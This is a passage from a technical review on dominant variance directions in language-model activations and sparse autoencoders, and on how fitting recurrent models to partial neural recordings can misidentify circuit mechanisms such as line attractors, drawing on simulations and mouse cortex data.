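|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

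In GPT-2, first tokens accounted for nearly all of the first component's dominance, although they made up at most 128 of the 9,811 tokens in the sample. Salfati's two dominant dimensions probably reflect the same effect. Leaving out first tokens doesn't remove the dominance in every model. In Gemma, the first component's share fell to 14.9% only when Delisle and Tan also left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. In Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations reduced the share at a middle layer from 99.1% to 2.5% in their analysis.

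Fixing the first component at its overall mean raises the loss in every model, so the component clearly matters. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, replacing it with its mean at each position works just as well as keeping the real value. These models need a very large activation at the start of the text, but that activation carries almost no information about the text's content. Later layers direct much of their attention to tokens with such large activations, a pattern known as an attention sink. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers to recognise properties such as topic and sentiment from GPT-2's activity. The classifiers were 80% accurate with or without the first component, and 38% accurate with that component alone.

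Training creates this dominant direction. In Pythia-160M, the first component holds 5% of the variance at the input, 93% after layer 3 and 64% after the last layer. In untrained copies, it never holds more than about 5%. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent it by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer. The extreme activation formed again inside the new channel, which suggests that it has a function.

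*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared 25 models and found that a few components held almost all the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, but not in Llama, Gemma or OLMo-2. It measured activity only at words, leaving out the special opening token where Llama and Gemma have their extreme values, which helps to explain why the models seem to differ. Even in the models where a few components held almost all the variance, simple classifiers could read grammatical features such as tense and number from the middle layers with over 90% accuracy.

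### How much of the perplexity result remains

Extreme tokens affect how Salfati's percentages should be interpreted. Suppose these tokens account for 95% of the variance. A projection that keeps 95% might then preserve nothing about ordinary tokens, so a perplexity of 3,441 would be unsurprising. Keeping 99% would preserve 80% of the ordinary variance, and keeping 99.9% would preserve 98%. The 99.9% case is the most informative because perplexity still triples, though some of that increase may come from errors that build up as the projection is repeated across blocks.

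*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which excluded extreme activations, supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed all the activity at one site in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then restored its components in order of strength. To recover 99% of the lost performance, they had to restore 96.9% of the dimensions of the residual stream and 95.3% of those of the MLP output, but only 39.1% of those of the attention output.

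Low variance is therefore a fairly good sign of low importance in the attention output, but not in the residual stream. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the weights of the attention output matrix, which shrink activity in many directions before it reaches the residual stream.

High-variance directions still matter. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) deleted GPT-2's top two components at every layer, and the loss rose by 7.0, compared with 0.1 when two random directions were deleted. The rise exceeds the 0.8 that Delisle and Tan found partly because Wang set two components to zero at every layer, whereas they replaced one component with its mean at one layer.

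Wang also looked for important directions in the weights. The method pools the matrices through which attention heads read from and write to the residual stream, finds the directions they share most, and picks the two most closely tied to a token's position. Deleting these two directions reduced GPT-2's ability to copy a repeated sequence by 92%, while the loss on ordinary text rose by only 1.6. Deleting the top two activity components reduced copying by a similar amount (87%) but damaged the model's other abilities far more. In GPT-2, the weight-based directions were therefore more specific to copying than the activity-based ones. In three Pythia models, however, deleting the weight-based directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7, so the method doesn't isolate copying in every model.

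### Few large directions, many meaningful ones

A feature's variance depends on how often it occurs as well as how large it is. Suppose one feature has a value of 10 on 1 token in 1,000 and is otherwise zero. Its variance is about 0.1. Another feature that varies on every token with a standard deviation of 3 has a variance of 9, about 90 times as much. But when the rare feature is present, it is more than three times as large as a typical fluctuation in the other feature, and it may determine which word comes next.

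Predicting language depends on many rarely used features. One token may depend on the name of a city and the next on an open bracket. A projection that discards the directions for both loses little variance but makes both predictions worse. Perplexity averages over all predictions, so it reflects the combined effect of losing many such features. By contrast, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that three components usually held over 90% of the variance in small transformers trained on sequences from a simple random process. A few components may be enough there because the task has few variables.

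Transformers can also use small differences between ordinary tokens even when a few others, such as the first token, have huge vectors, because they typically rescale each token's vector separately before attention and the MLP. In Pythia-160M, the final rescaling alone reduces the first component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%.

Many researchers think that language models store features in superposition, along directions that are only nearly at right angles. GPT-2 could then have far more than 768 meaningful directions in its 768-dimensional activations. PCA can't recover such a set because it returns at most 768 directions, all exactly at right angles.

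### Ranking by error or by damage

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. They learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each activation from a few of them. But they usually learn by minimising squared error, which again gives the most weight to directions with high variance. Lampinen and colleagues warned in 2024 that these tools might therefore miss features that matter to the computation.

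Delisle and Tan measured how badly this can distort the standard score. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, then

total error = w × (error along PC1) + (1 − w) × (error elsewhere),

where each error is the fraction of variance left unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − w is about 0.0011. Their autoencoders missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, but this added only 0.0004 to the total error, so the score was 99.96%.

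Ranking features by the damage their removal causes didn't pick out features that recur across training runs. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. For 50 features chosen at random, the figure was between 19 and 27 in the five most affected models, which include GPT-2.

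This happens because several tilted directions can add up to one large component in many ways. The vector (10, 0), for instance, is the sum of (5, 5) and (5, −5), but another training run might use (5, 8) and (5, −8). Removing (5, −5) from the first sum leaves (5, 5), which has an error of 5 in a direction where the original was zero. The damage is real, but it comes mostly from the broken cancellation, so it is weak evidence of what the language model itself uses.

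As a remedy, Delisle and Tan remove the first component before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in another run, compared with 4–39.5% before. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the first component also fell by a third.

Many published autoencoders already avoid the worst of this problem by rescaling activations or leaving out extreme tokens. For several widely used sets, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the first component was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports a similar check on five models. Leaving out extreme tokens changed the score by less than 0.03 in four of them, but in Qwen3-8B those tokens accounted for most of the error. An analyst can see how much extreme tokens affect the score by computing it with and without them.

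Lampinen and colleagues point out that a method that ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would mostly describe noise. In the two-feature network, the outputs depend directly on only two directions of the last hidden layer, so most of the others are irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

Lampinen and colleagues also argue that interventions only partly solve the problem. Researchers usually choose which features to alter or delete using PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never consider a low-variance feature. Strongly altering one feature can also mask the contribution of another. One safeguard is to test a simplified model on harder inputs as well as familiar ones. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers in which keeping only the top components of the signals that determine attention preserved accuracy on familiar data but not on more difficult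 tests.

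## Inferring the circuit from recorded activity

Researchers usually have only recordings of a brain's activity, often from a small share of its neurons. Many therefore train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings and then study the fitted network in place of the real circuit, for instance by searching it for fixed points. The fitted network is informative about the real circuit only if the two share a mechanism, which is hard to check when the brain's wiring is unknown. Simulated circuits allow a fairer test because their mechanism is known.

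### Two circuits, one diagnosis

*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth et al., 2024) simulates two linear networks that keep a running total of an input signal. The first is a line attractor. One pattern of activity across its 500 units excites itself strongly enough to cancel 99.9% of the leak, so it fades with a time constant of 1,000τ, compared with 1.25τ for every other pattern. The second is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself, so all the eigenvalues of its weight matrix are zero. The chain retains an input only because the signal takes time to travel along it. Extra connections from each pattern to the last one keep the activity approximately low-dimensional.

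They then recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted the recordings with a linear model that had five latent variables. Both fits followed the recorded activity closely. Some neuroscientists count a circuit as an approximate line attractor if its longest time constant is more than twice the second longest. This ratio was above 64 in both fits, so the test correctly identifies the line attractor but also misclassifies the chain, which has no slow pattern.

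A chain whose stages each have time constant τ needs many stages to hold a signal for long. Five latent variables are too few, so the model can only reproduce the long memory if one of them excites itself. The choice of five therefore determined the mechanism before the fitting began. Analysts commonly choose the smallest number of latent variables that captures a set share of the variance, and Qian and colleagues found that this rule would have selected at most two here. When activity is slow and low-dimensional, this usual procedure leads almost automatically to a model with an attractor.

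### How a hidden unit turns into self-excitation

In a linear network with independent noise in every unit, the error has an exact formula. Let B be the true recurrent weights, S the covariance matrix of the whole network's activity, and P the matrix that picks out the recorded units. Given an unlimited recording and no penalty on large weights, the fitted weights are

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹.

The first part, PBSPᵀ, is the covariance between the recurrent drive to the recorded units and their activity. The second part divides this by the covariance of that activity. The formula is therefore a linear regression that estimates the drive from the recorded units alone. If we record every unit, P is the identity matrix and Â equals B.

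Suppose that unit 1 drives unit 2 with weight w, there are no other connections, and we record only unit 2. We measure time in units of τ and scale the noise so that a unit without recurrent input has a variance of ½. The leak shrinks the covariance between the two units at a rate of 2, while the connection adds to it at a rate of w × ½, so the covariance settles at w/4. In the same way, the variance of unit 2 settles at ½ + w²/4. The drive to unit 2 is w times the activity of unit 1, and its covariance with unit 2 is w × w/4. The fitted weight of unit 2 onto itself is then

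Â = (w²/4) / (½ + w²/4) = w²/(2 + w²).

The true weight is zero, but at w = 4 the fitted weight is 16/18, or about 0.89. This cancels eight-ninths of the leak, so the fitted time constant, τ/(1 − Â), is nine times the true one. The regression attributes unit 2's input from unit 1 to unit 2 itself, because unit 2's activity is the only available evidence about unit 1.

This model reproduces the variance of unit 2 exactly, as well as how quickly the unit's activity initially becomes less correlated with its past. But after a delay of 3τ, the correlation between the unit's present and past activity is 0.18 in the true circuit and 0.72 in the model. An analyst who compared correlations at long delays would catch the mistake here, but methods that use past measurements don't always help. Qian and colleagues found that delay embeddings, which reconstruct a system's state from several successive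 measurements, did not appear to distinguish the two integrators.

Symmetric wiring produces the opposite error. If the two units excite each other with weight 0.9, the slowest pattern has a time constant of 10τ, but the formula gives a fitted weight of 0.9², or 0.81, and therefore a time constant of 5.3τ.

| True circuit, one of two units recorded | Longest true time constant | Fitted self-weight | Fitted time constant |
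|---|---|---|---|
| One-way connection, w = 4 | τ | 0.89 | 9τ |
| One-way connection, w = 2.92 | τ | 0.81 | 5.3τ |
| Mutual connection, w = 0.9 | 10τ | 0.81 | 5.3τ |

The last two circuits yield the same fitted model, although only one has a feedback loop. For symmetric networks of any size, Qian and colleagues proved that the fitted eigenvalues never exceed the largest true one, so the fit can't contain a pattern slower than the slowest in the network. They also proved that if a symmetric network has a sufficiently precise line attractor, the fit has one too, even if we record only a small fraction of the units.

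### Longer chains and low-rank circuits

Suppose we record only the last few units of a long chain in which each unit drives the next. As the hidden part of the chain grows, the fitted matrix keeps the correct connections between the recorded units and adds one false connection, from the first recorded unit to itself, with a weight that approaches 1. Only that unit receives input from the hidden units, so the fit replaces the hidden chain with a single self-exciting unit.

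The same error can occur in low-rank networks. The rank-one network described earlier, with a mode of strength 20 and input and output patterns at right angles, has no nonzero eigenvalue. If the network is large and we record 5% of its units, the formula gives an eigenvalue of 0.88 and a time constant of 8.6τ. Recording half the units lowers these to 0.66 and 2.9τ, which is still a clear error. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, recording 5% of the units in a rank-two network of this type gave a false line attractor, and recording 5% in a rank-three network gave a false plane of nearly stable states.

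Nonlinear units make larger errors possible, because a fitted tanh network can have eigenvalues above 1 without its activity growing forever. Qian and colleagues fitted tanh networks to a low-rank network that settles to rest without input, and some fits had eigenvalues above 1. These models had stable states or steady oscillations that the original lacked. Four fitting methods produced false oscillations when fitted to activity from 5% or 10% of the units. Adding hidden units to the fitted network to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not remove the problem.

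### A simulated zebrafish with every unit recorded

A fit can find the wrong mechanism even when every unit being modeled is recorded, so partial recording can't be the only problem. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving stripes. They recorded all 36 units in the part of its circuit they wanted to model. Eight units in an early visual area drive 24 units in a later one, and those 24 drive four command units. The 24 later units are not connected to one another.

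A language model wrote and revised hundreds of candidate models as computer code, and the search kept those with the lowest prediction error. On the types of stimulus the search had used, the best model's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. Its error was much higher on a type the search had not used. Lueckmann and colleagues then calculated how a small change in each unit would alter the best model's next prediction. The model omitted most of the early area's influence and instead contained strong, spurious connections among the 24 later units.

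A likely reason is that the later units all compute their activity from the same eight early ones. Their signals are therefore redundant, so the recent activity of one later unit helps predict the next activity of another even though the two are not connected.

In a second search, the researchers provided a list of which connections exist, without their signs or strengths. The best model recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative strengths of the connections. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller than in the first search, and it predicted the response to a perturbation much better. The instructions for this search also described the circuit's layered organisation and the role of each external input, so the list of connections may not explain all of the improvement.

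When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit without its visual input, it predicted the recordings worse than a crude rule that activity stays at its average. Activity in the circuit dies away without input, but the fish was constantly watching stripes during the recordings. An analyst who leaves out an important input and ranks models by prediction error may therefore reject the correct model.

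### Which weights the activity determines

If the activity of a noiseless network has d dimensions, it constrains only d combinations of each unit's incoming weights. These constraints are sometimes enough to determine the sign of a single weight. Biswas and Fitzgerald worked out exactly when this happens in networks with steady responses, assuming researchers can observe every relevant neuron.

Take one target neuron with N inputs, and suppose that the patterns of input activity all have length one and lie at right angles to one another. Let y be the overall strength of the target's responses, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the target responds to every pattern, the weight from input j is

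wⱼ = y eⱼ + (a free part).

Here eⱼ measures how well the activity of input j matches the responses of the target. The free part comes from the directions that no pattern has tested. It has no limit unless we assume a maximum length L for the vector of incoming weights, in which case its size is at most

uⱼ √(L² − y²), with uⱼ² = 1 − (the sum of the squared activities of input j).

The sign of the weight is certain if the known part exceeds this limit. This condition is hard to meet when activity is low-dimensional. With 100 inputs and ten patterns, a typical input has uⱼ² = 0.9 and eⱼ = 0.1, and the sign of its weight is certain only if y is at least 99.4% of L. The shortest weight vector that produces the responses has length y, so we would have to know that the real weight vector is barely longer than that. Even for an input whose activity matches the target as closely as ten patterns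 allow, we would have to know that the real weight vector is at most about 5% longer.

Silent responses make the weights harder to infer. If an input was active in a way that should have excited the target, given how the two usually vary together, but the target stayed silent, that pattern counts as untested. Measurement error can have the same effect on a weak response. Once the permitted error is as large as the response, a model in which the target stays silent also fits, and another combination of weights can vary freely in one direction. When a sign does pass the test, every set of weights that fits the model must include the connection, so the result is a firm prediction that an anatomist can check.

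Independent noise in every unit can provide the missing information, because it drives activity in the untested directions too. Measurement error doesn't help, because it never passes through the weights. Even with noise in every unit, weights that act on directions with little variance take the longest to estimate, because the recording length needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the variance in a direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a recording a hundred times as long.

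*Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026), a study of simulated networks modelled on neurons grown in a dish, reports that the inferred wiring was most accurate when the activity was most complex, except in highly modular networks. Earlier work had shown that bursts across a whole network can badly distort such inferences. Almost all neurons become active together during a burst, so their activity gives little information about which neurons are connected.

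Researchers can also reduce the problem of hidden neurons by recording different ones on different days, though any neuron that is never recorded stays hidden. In *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, Simeon (2026) estimates the covariance of each pair of neurons from the sessions that include both, then calculates the weights from all the covariances together. This requires many sessions if each records only a small share of the neurons. If each session records a random 5%, a given pair appears together in only one session in 400 on average.

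### Adding the wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the synaptic connections in a piece of brain. It supplies most of the unknown weights but leaves out properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to a given input. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave a model the true wiring of a simulated network and fitted the missing neuron properties to recordings of a few units. The model then predicted the activity of the unrecorded units well above chance. This also worked for simulated networks built on the connectomes of two fly circuits, one for movement in the larva and one for sense of direction in the adult. Models without the connectome failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded units.

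The number of neurons that had to be recorded to infer the activity of the rest depended on the dimension of the activity, not on the size of the network. In a rank-one network without input, the pre-activation of each unit is the single latent variable κ times the unit's entry in the output pattern m. If we know m from the wiring, recording one unit gives us κ, and we can use κ to calculate the state of all the others. If we don't know m, we can't infer the others from one recorded unit. Low-dimensional activity therefore makes it easier to infer unrecorded activity when the wiring is known, although it makes the weights harder to infer when they are unknown.

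In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran notes that a connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics of a network that performs a particular task. The missing properties have to be inferred from other information, which can be the task itself instead of a recording. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) trained a model with the fly's measured wiring to detect visual motion, and its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 experimental studies. This is an impressive result, but the system's function was already well understood, and nobody can specify the task so precisely for most brain areas.

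### Finding a variable without finding its law

A fitted model that contains the right hidden variables may still be wrong about how they change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this with the classic equations for a single neuron, in which three hidden variables, n, m and h, control how easily electric current crosses the cell's membrane. They trained models to predict simulated voltage and current without access to the hidden variables, then checked whether the models had found them.

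A decoder that used the model's latent variables and the voltage reconstructed m with an R² above 0.99. Part of this apparent success came from the voltage, which alone predicted m with an R² of 0.976. On the same data points, the rate at which the decoded m changed agreed poorly with the true equations, with an average R² between 0.11 and 0.30 depending on the size of the model. A high score on this test was possible, since known transformations of the true variables scored at least 0.97.

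Small errors matter more for fast variables. Each hidden variable moves towards a target value at a rate set by its time constant, so an error in the variable produces an error in its rate of change equal to the error divided by the time constant. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant is 5 milliseconds, and 0.05 per millisecond when it is 0.2 milliseconds. Errors in the model's own dynamics can add to this or partly cancel it, so two models that decode m equally well can differ greatly in how well they describe its rate of change. The low score therefore applies to the model together with its decoder, and a different decoder might do better.

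The study also shows the risk of choosing the number of latent variables by variance. In 13 of 15 models with four to six latent variables, three principal components explained at least 95% of the latent variance. Yet when Zang and colleagues decoded the hidden variables under new experimental protocols, the average R² was 0.38 for models with three latent variables, 0.81 for five and 0.84 for six. The extra variables added little variance but seemed to help in new conditions, as the minor components did in Hawes and Nolan's agents. This evidence is less direct, because Zang and colleagues compared separately trained models rather than the same model with and without its minor components.

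Slow variables are also difficult to infer. A population can hold a memory far longer than τ only if its self-excitation almost exactly balances the leak, so a small error in estimating the self-excitation greatly changes the inferred lifetime of the memory. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analysed a simple model of a two-state memory and found that the error in the estimated growth rate is proportional to the memory's time constant divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A memory that lasts 100 times longer therefore requires 10,000 times as many recorded neurons for the same accuracy. The paper suggests that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a circuit represents at one moment, but that predicting its activity over several seconds could take millions. The formula comes from this simple model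 and holds only when the recorded neurons are a small fraction of the population, so the contrast between decoding and prediction is more reliable than the specific numbers.

### Variance spectra in the visual cortex

Large recordings from mouse visual cortex seem to contradict the idea that brains compute with a few latent variables. The variance along the n-th principal component falls off slowly, roughly as a power law n^(−α). Earlier studies found an α of about 1.04 for responses to natural images and 1.14 for spontaneous activity, when the mouse sees no stimulus. Because these exponents are so close to 1, the many components after the first few together account for a substantial part of the variance.

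But a slow decline doesn't rule out a low-dimensional mechanism. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, built a network that has both. Its units sit on a ring, and the weight between two units follows a shifted cosine of the angle between them, so the weight matrix has rank two. The pre-activations soon settle into a steady rotation in a plane, so they are exactly two-dimensional. Each unit then applies a step function, which outputs 1 if the pre-activation is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

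As the state rotates, each unit is on for half a turn and off for the other half, so its activity is a square wave. A square wave is a sum of sine waves at odd multiples of the rotation frequency, with variances proportional to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on. The units switch at different times, so each frequency takes up two principal components, a sine and a cosine. The variances therefore come in equal pairs that follow a power law with α = 2, and no finite number of components contains all the activity.

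Other measures of dimensionality give much lower figures for the same network. Its post-activations have a participation ratio of exactly 3. Nine components account for 95% of the variance, and 41 account for 99%. Schmutz and colleagues call activity high-dimensional when the variances have a heavy tail, whatever the participation ratio.

The exponent depends on the shape of the nonlinear function as well as the number of latent variables. For latent variables spread evenly over a sphere and random weights from them to the neurons, Schmutz and colleagues conjecture that

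α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1),

where d is the number of latent variables and p describes the nonlinear function. For a step function p is 0, for a rectified linear unit it is 1, and for a rectified unit that squares its input it is 2. A function with a sharper edge has a lower p and produces more variance at high frequencies. The ring network has d = 2 and p = 0, which gives α = 2 as required. Simulations with two to four latent variables agreed with the formula, but nobody has proved it in general.

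The exponent alone isn't enough to infer the number of latent variables, d, because the formula also depends on the type of unit. If α is 1.14, d is about 8 for step units and about 22 for rectified linear units. If α is 1.04, d is 26 for step units and 76 for rectified linear units. When α is near 1, small errors in it also change d substantially. For rectified linear units, d is 31 if α is 1.10 and 16 if α is 1.20. The exponent also can't rule out that the pre-activations are already high-dimensional.

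### Counting latent variables in mice

To resolve the ambiguity, Schmutz and colleagues recorded about 19,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. They fitted a model that compresses the activity of 500 neurons into d latent variables and uses these to predict the activity of 1,000 other neurons. For each predicted neuron, the model passes a weighted sum of the latent variables through one simple nonlinear function, whose power p is learned from the data. Because this last step is so restricted, d can serve as an estimate of the dimension of the pre-activations. For visual stimuli, they took the two groups' activity from different presentations of the same stimulus, which removed activity unrelated to it.

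The table gives the average number of dimensions needed to reach 95% of the variance that the models could explain, with a purely linear model for comparison.

| Condition | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting gratings (moving stripes) | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Spontaneous activity | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

Schmutz and colleagues conclude that a few latent variables, followed by a nonlinear step in each neuron, account for the high-dimensional activity in the first two conditions. The results from the gratings support this well. Allowing for the nonlinear step cuts the number of variables needed by more than half, and some of the latent variables resemble the sine and cosine of the stripes' direction, which is the only information about the stripes a simple visual neuron would need.

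The case is weaker for spontaneous activity because the linear model needs almost the same number of dimensions. The nonlinear step therefore explains little of the difference between seven latent variables and a heavy tail. The 95% criterion may matter more, since it ignores most of the tail. The study did not re-estimate the tail in its own recordings and fitted only highly responsive neurons, so it does not show how much of the tail's slow decline comes from the nonlinear step.

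Natural images clearly needed more latent variables than the other conditions. The linear model's lower count is misleading because that model explained less of the variance. Schmutz and colleagues caution that a better model might need fewer, since each session supplied only a few thousand training examples and the fitting can get stuck in a poor solution. But it would be surprising if the number fell to seven, because natural images differ from one another in far more ways than gratings do, and a visual area has to preserve many of those differences.

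None of these counts gives the rank of the recurrent weights, because the dimensions may come from the inputs. During spontaneous activity the latent variables varied with the mouse's running speed, so signals from outside the visual cortex may well have produced them. The 94 dimensions could also reflect 94 dimensions of input from the eyes, with the recurrent connections adding little. One would have to record the inputs or interfere with the connections to tell which of the two produced the dimensions.

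### What recordings alone can support

Recordings are good evidence about activity under the experiment's conditions. They can show how many dimensions the activity has by a stated measure, which variables one can decode from it, and how long a memory lasts. A fitted model can also forecast activity in similar conditions, whatever its mechanism. If an animal's behaviour depends on a signal that persists for ten seconds, the persistence is itself a finding, even if the recordings don't show whether a line attractor or a chain produces it.

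Fitted models can also provide evidence against a mechanism. The results for symmetric networks imply that a precise line attractor should show up in a fit even when most neurons are hidden. A good fit with no slow pattern is therefore evidence against such an attractor. A slow pattern is much weaker evidence for one, because chains and low-rank networks also produce slow patterns. This difference matters for studies that have used fitted models to propose line attractors for aggression and reward tracking.

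A useful control is to simulate each rival circuit, record the same fraction of its units for the same length of time as in the experiment, and apply the same fitting method. If the method finds a line attractor in a simulated chain, finding one in the brain doesn't rule out a chain. Testing a model on whole types of stimulus left out of the fitting is better than testing it on left-out trials, as the zebrafish models show, but a model can pass that test and still be wrong about untested conditions.

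Claims about which connections sustain the activity need further evidence, such as how the circuit responds to a perturbation. In the two-unit example, 5% of a push to unit 2 remains after 3τ in the true circuit, while the fitted model predicts 72%. O'Shea, Duncker and their colleagues ran this type of experiment in the motor cortex of monkeys, using light to drive neurons directly. According to Qian and colleagues, models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the response, whereas models with low-rank weights captured how fast the activity returned to its usual subspace. This supports a low-rank description of how the circuit responds, but it doesn't show that the synapses form a low-rank matrix.

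It is still unclear how precisely an experimenter must target the neurons. If stimulation pushes activity along a line attractor, the effect should persist, but a push in any other direction should fade. In a chain, the effect depends on which stage the stimulation reaches, and stimulating many neurons at once would mix the stages. Simeon found in his simulations of small circuits that stimulation made the weights easier to identify but disrupted the circuit's own dynamics. The best amount of stimulation depended on how much of the network the experimenter could record.
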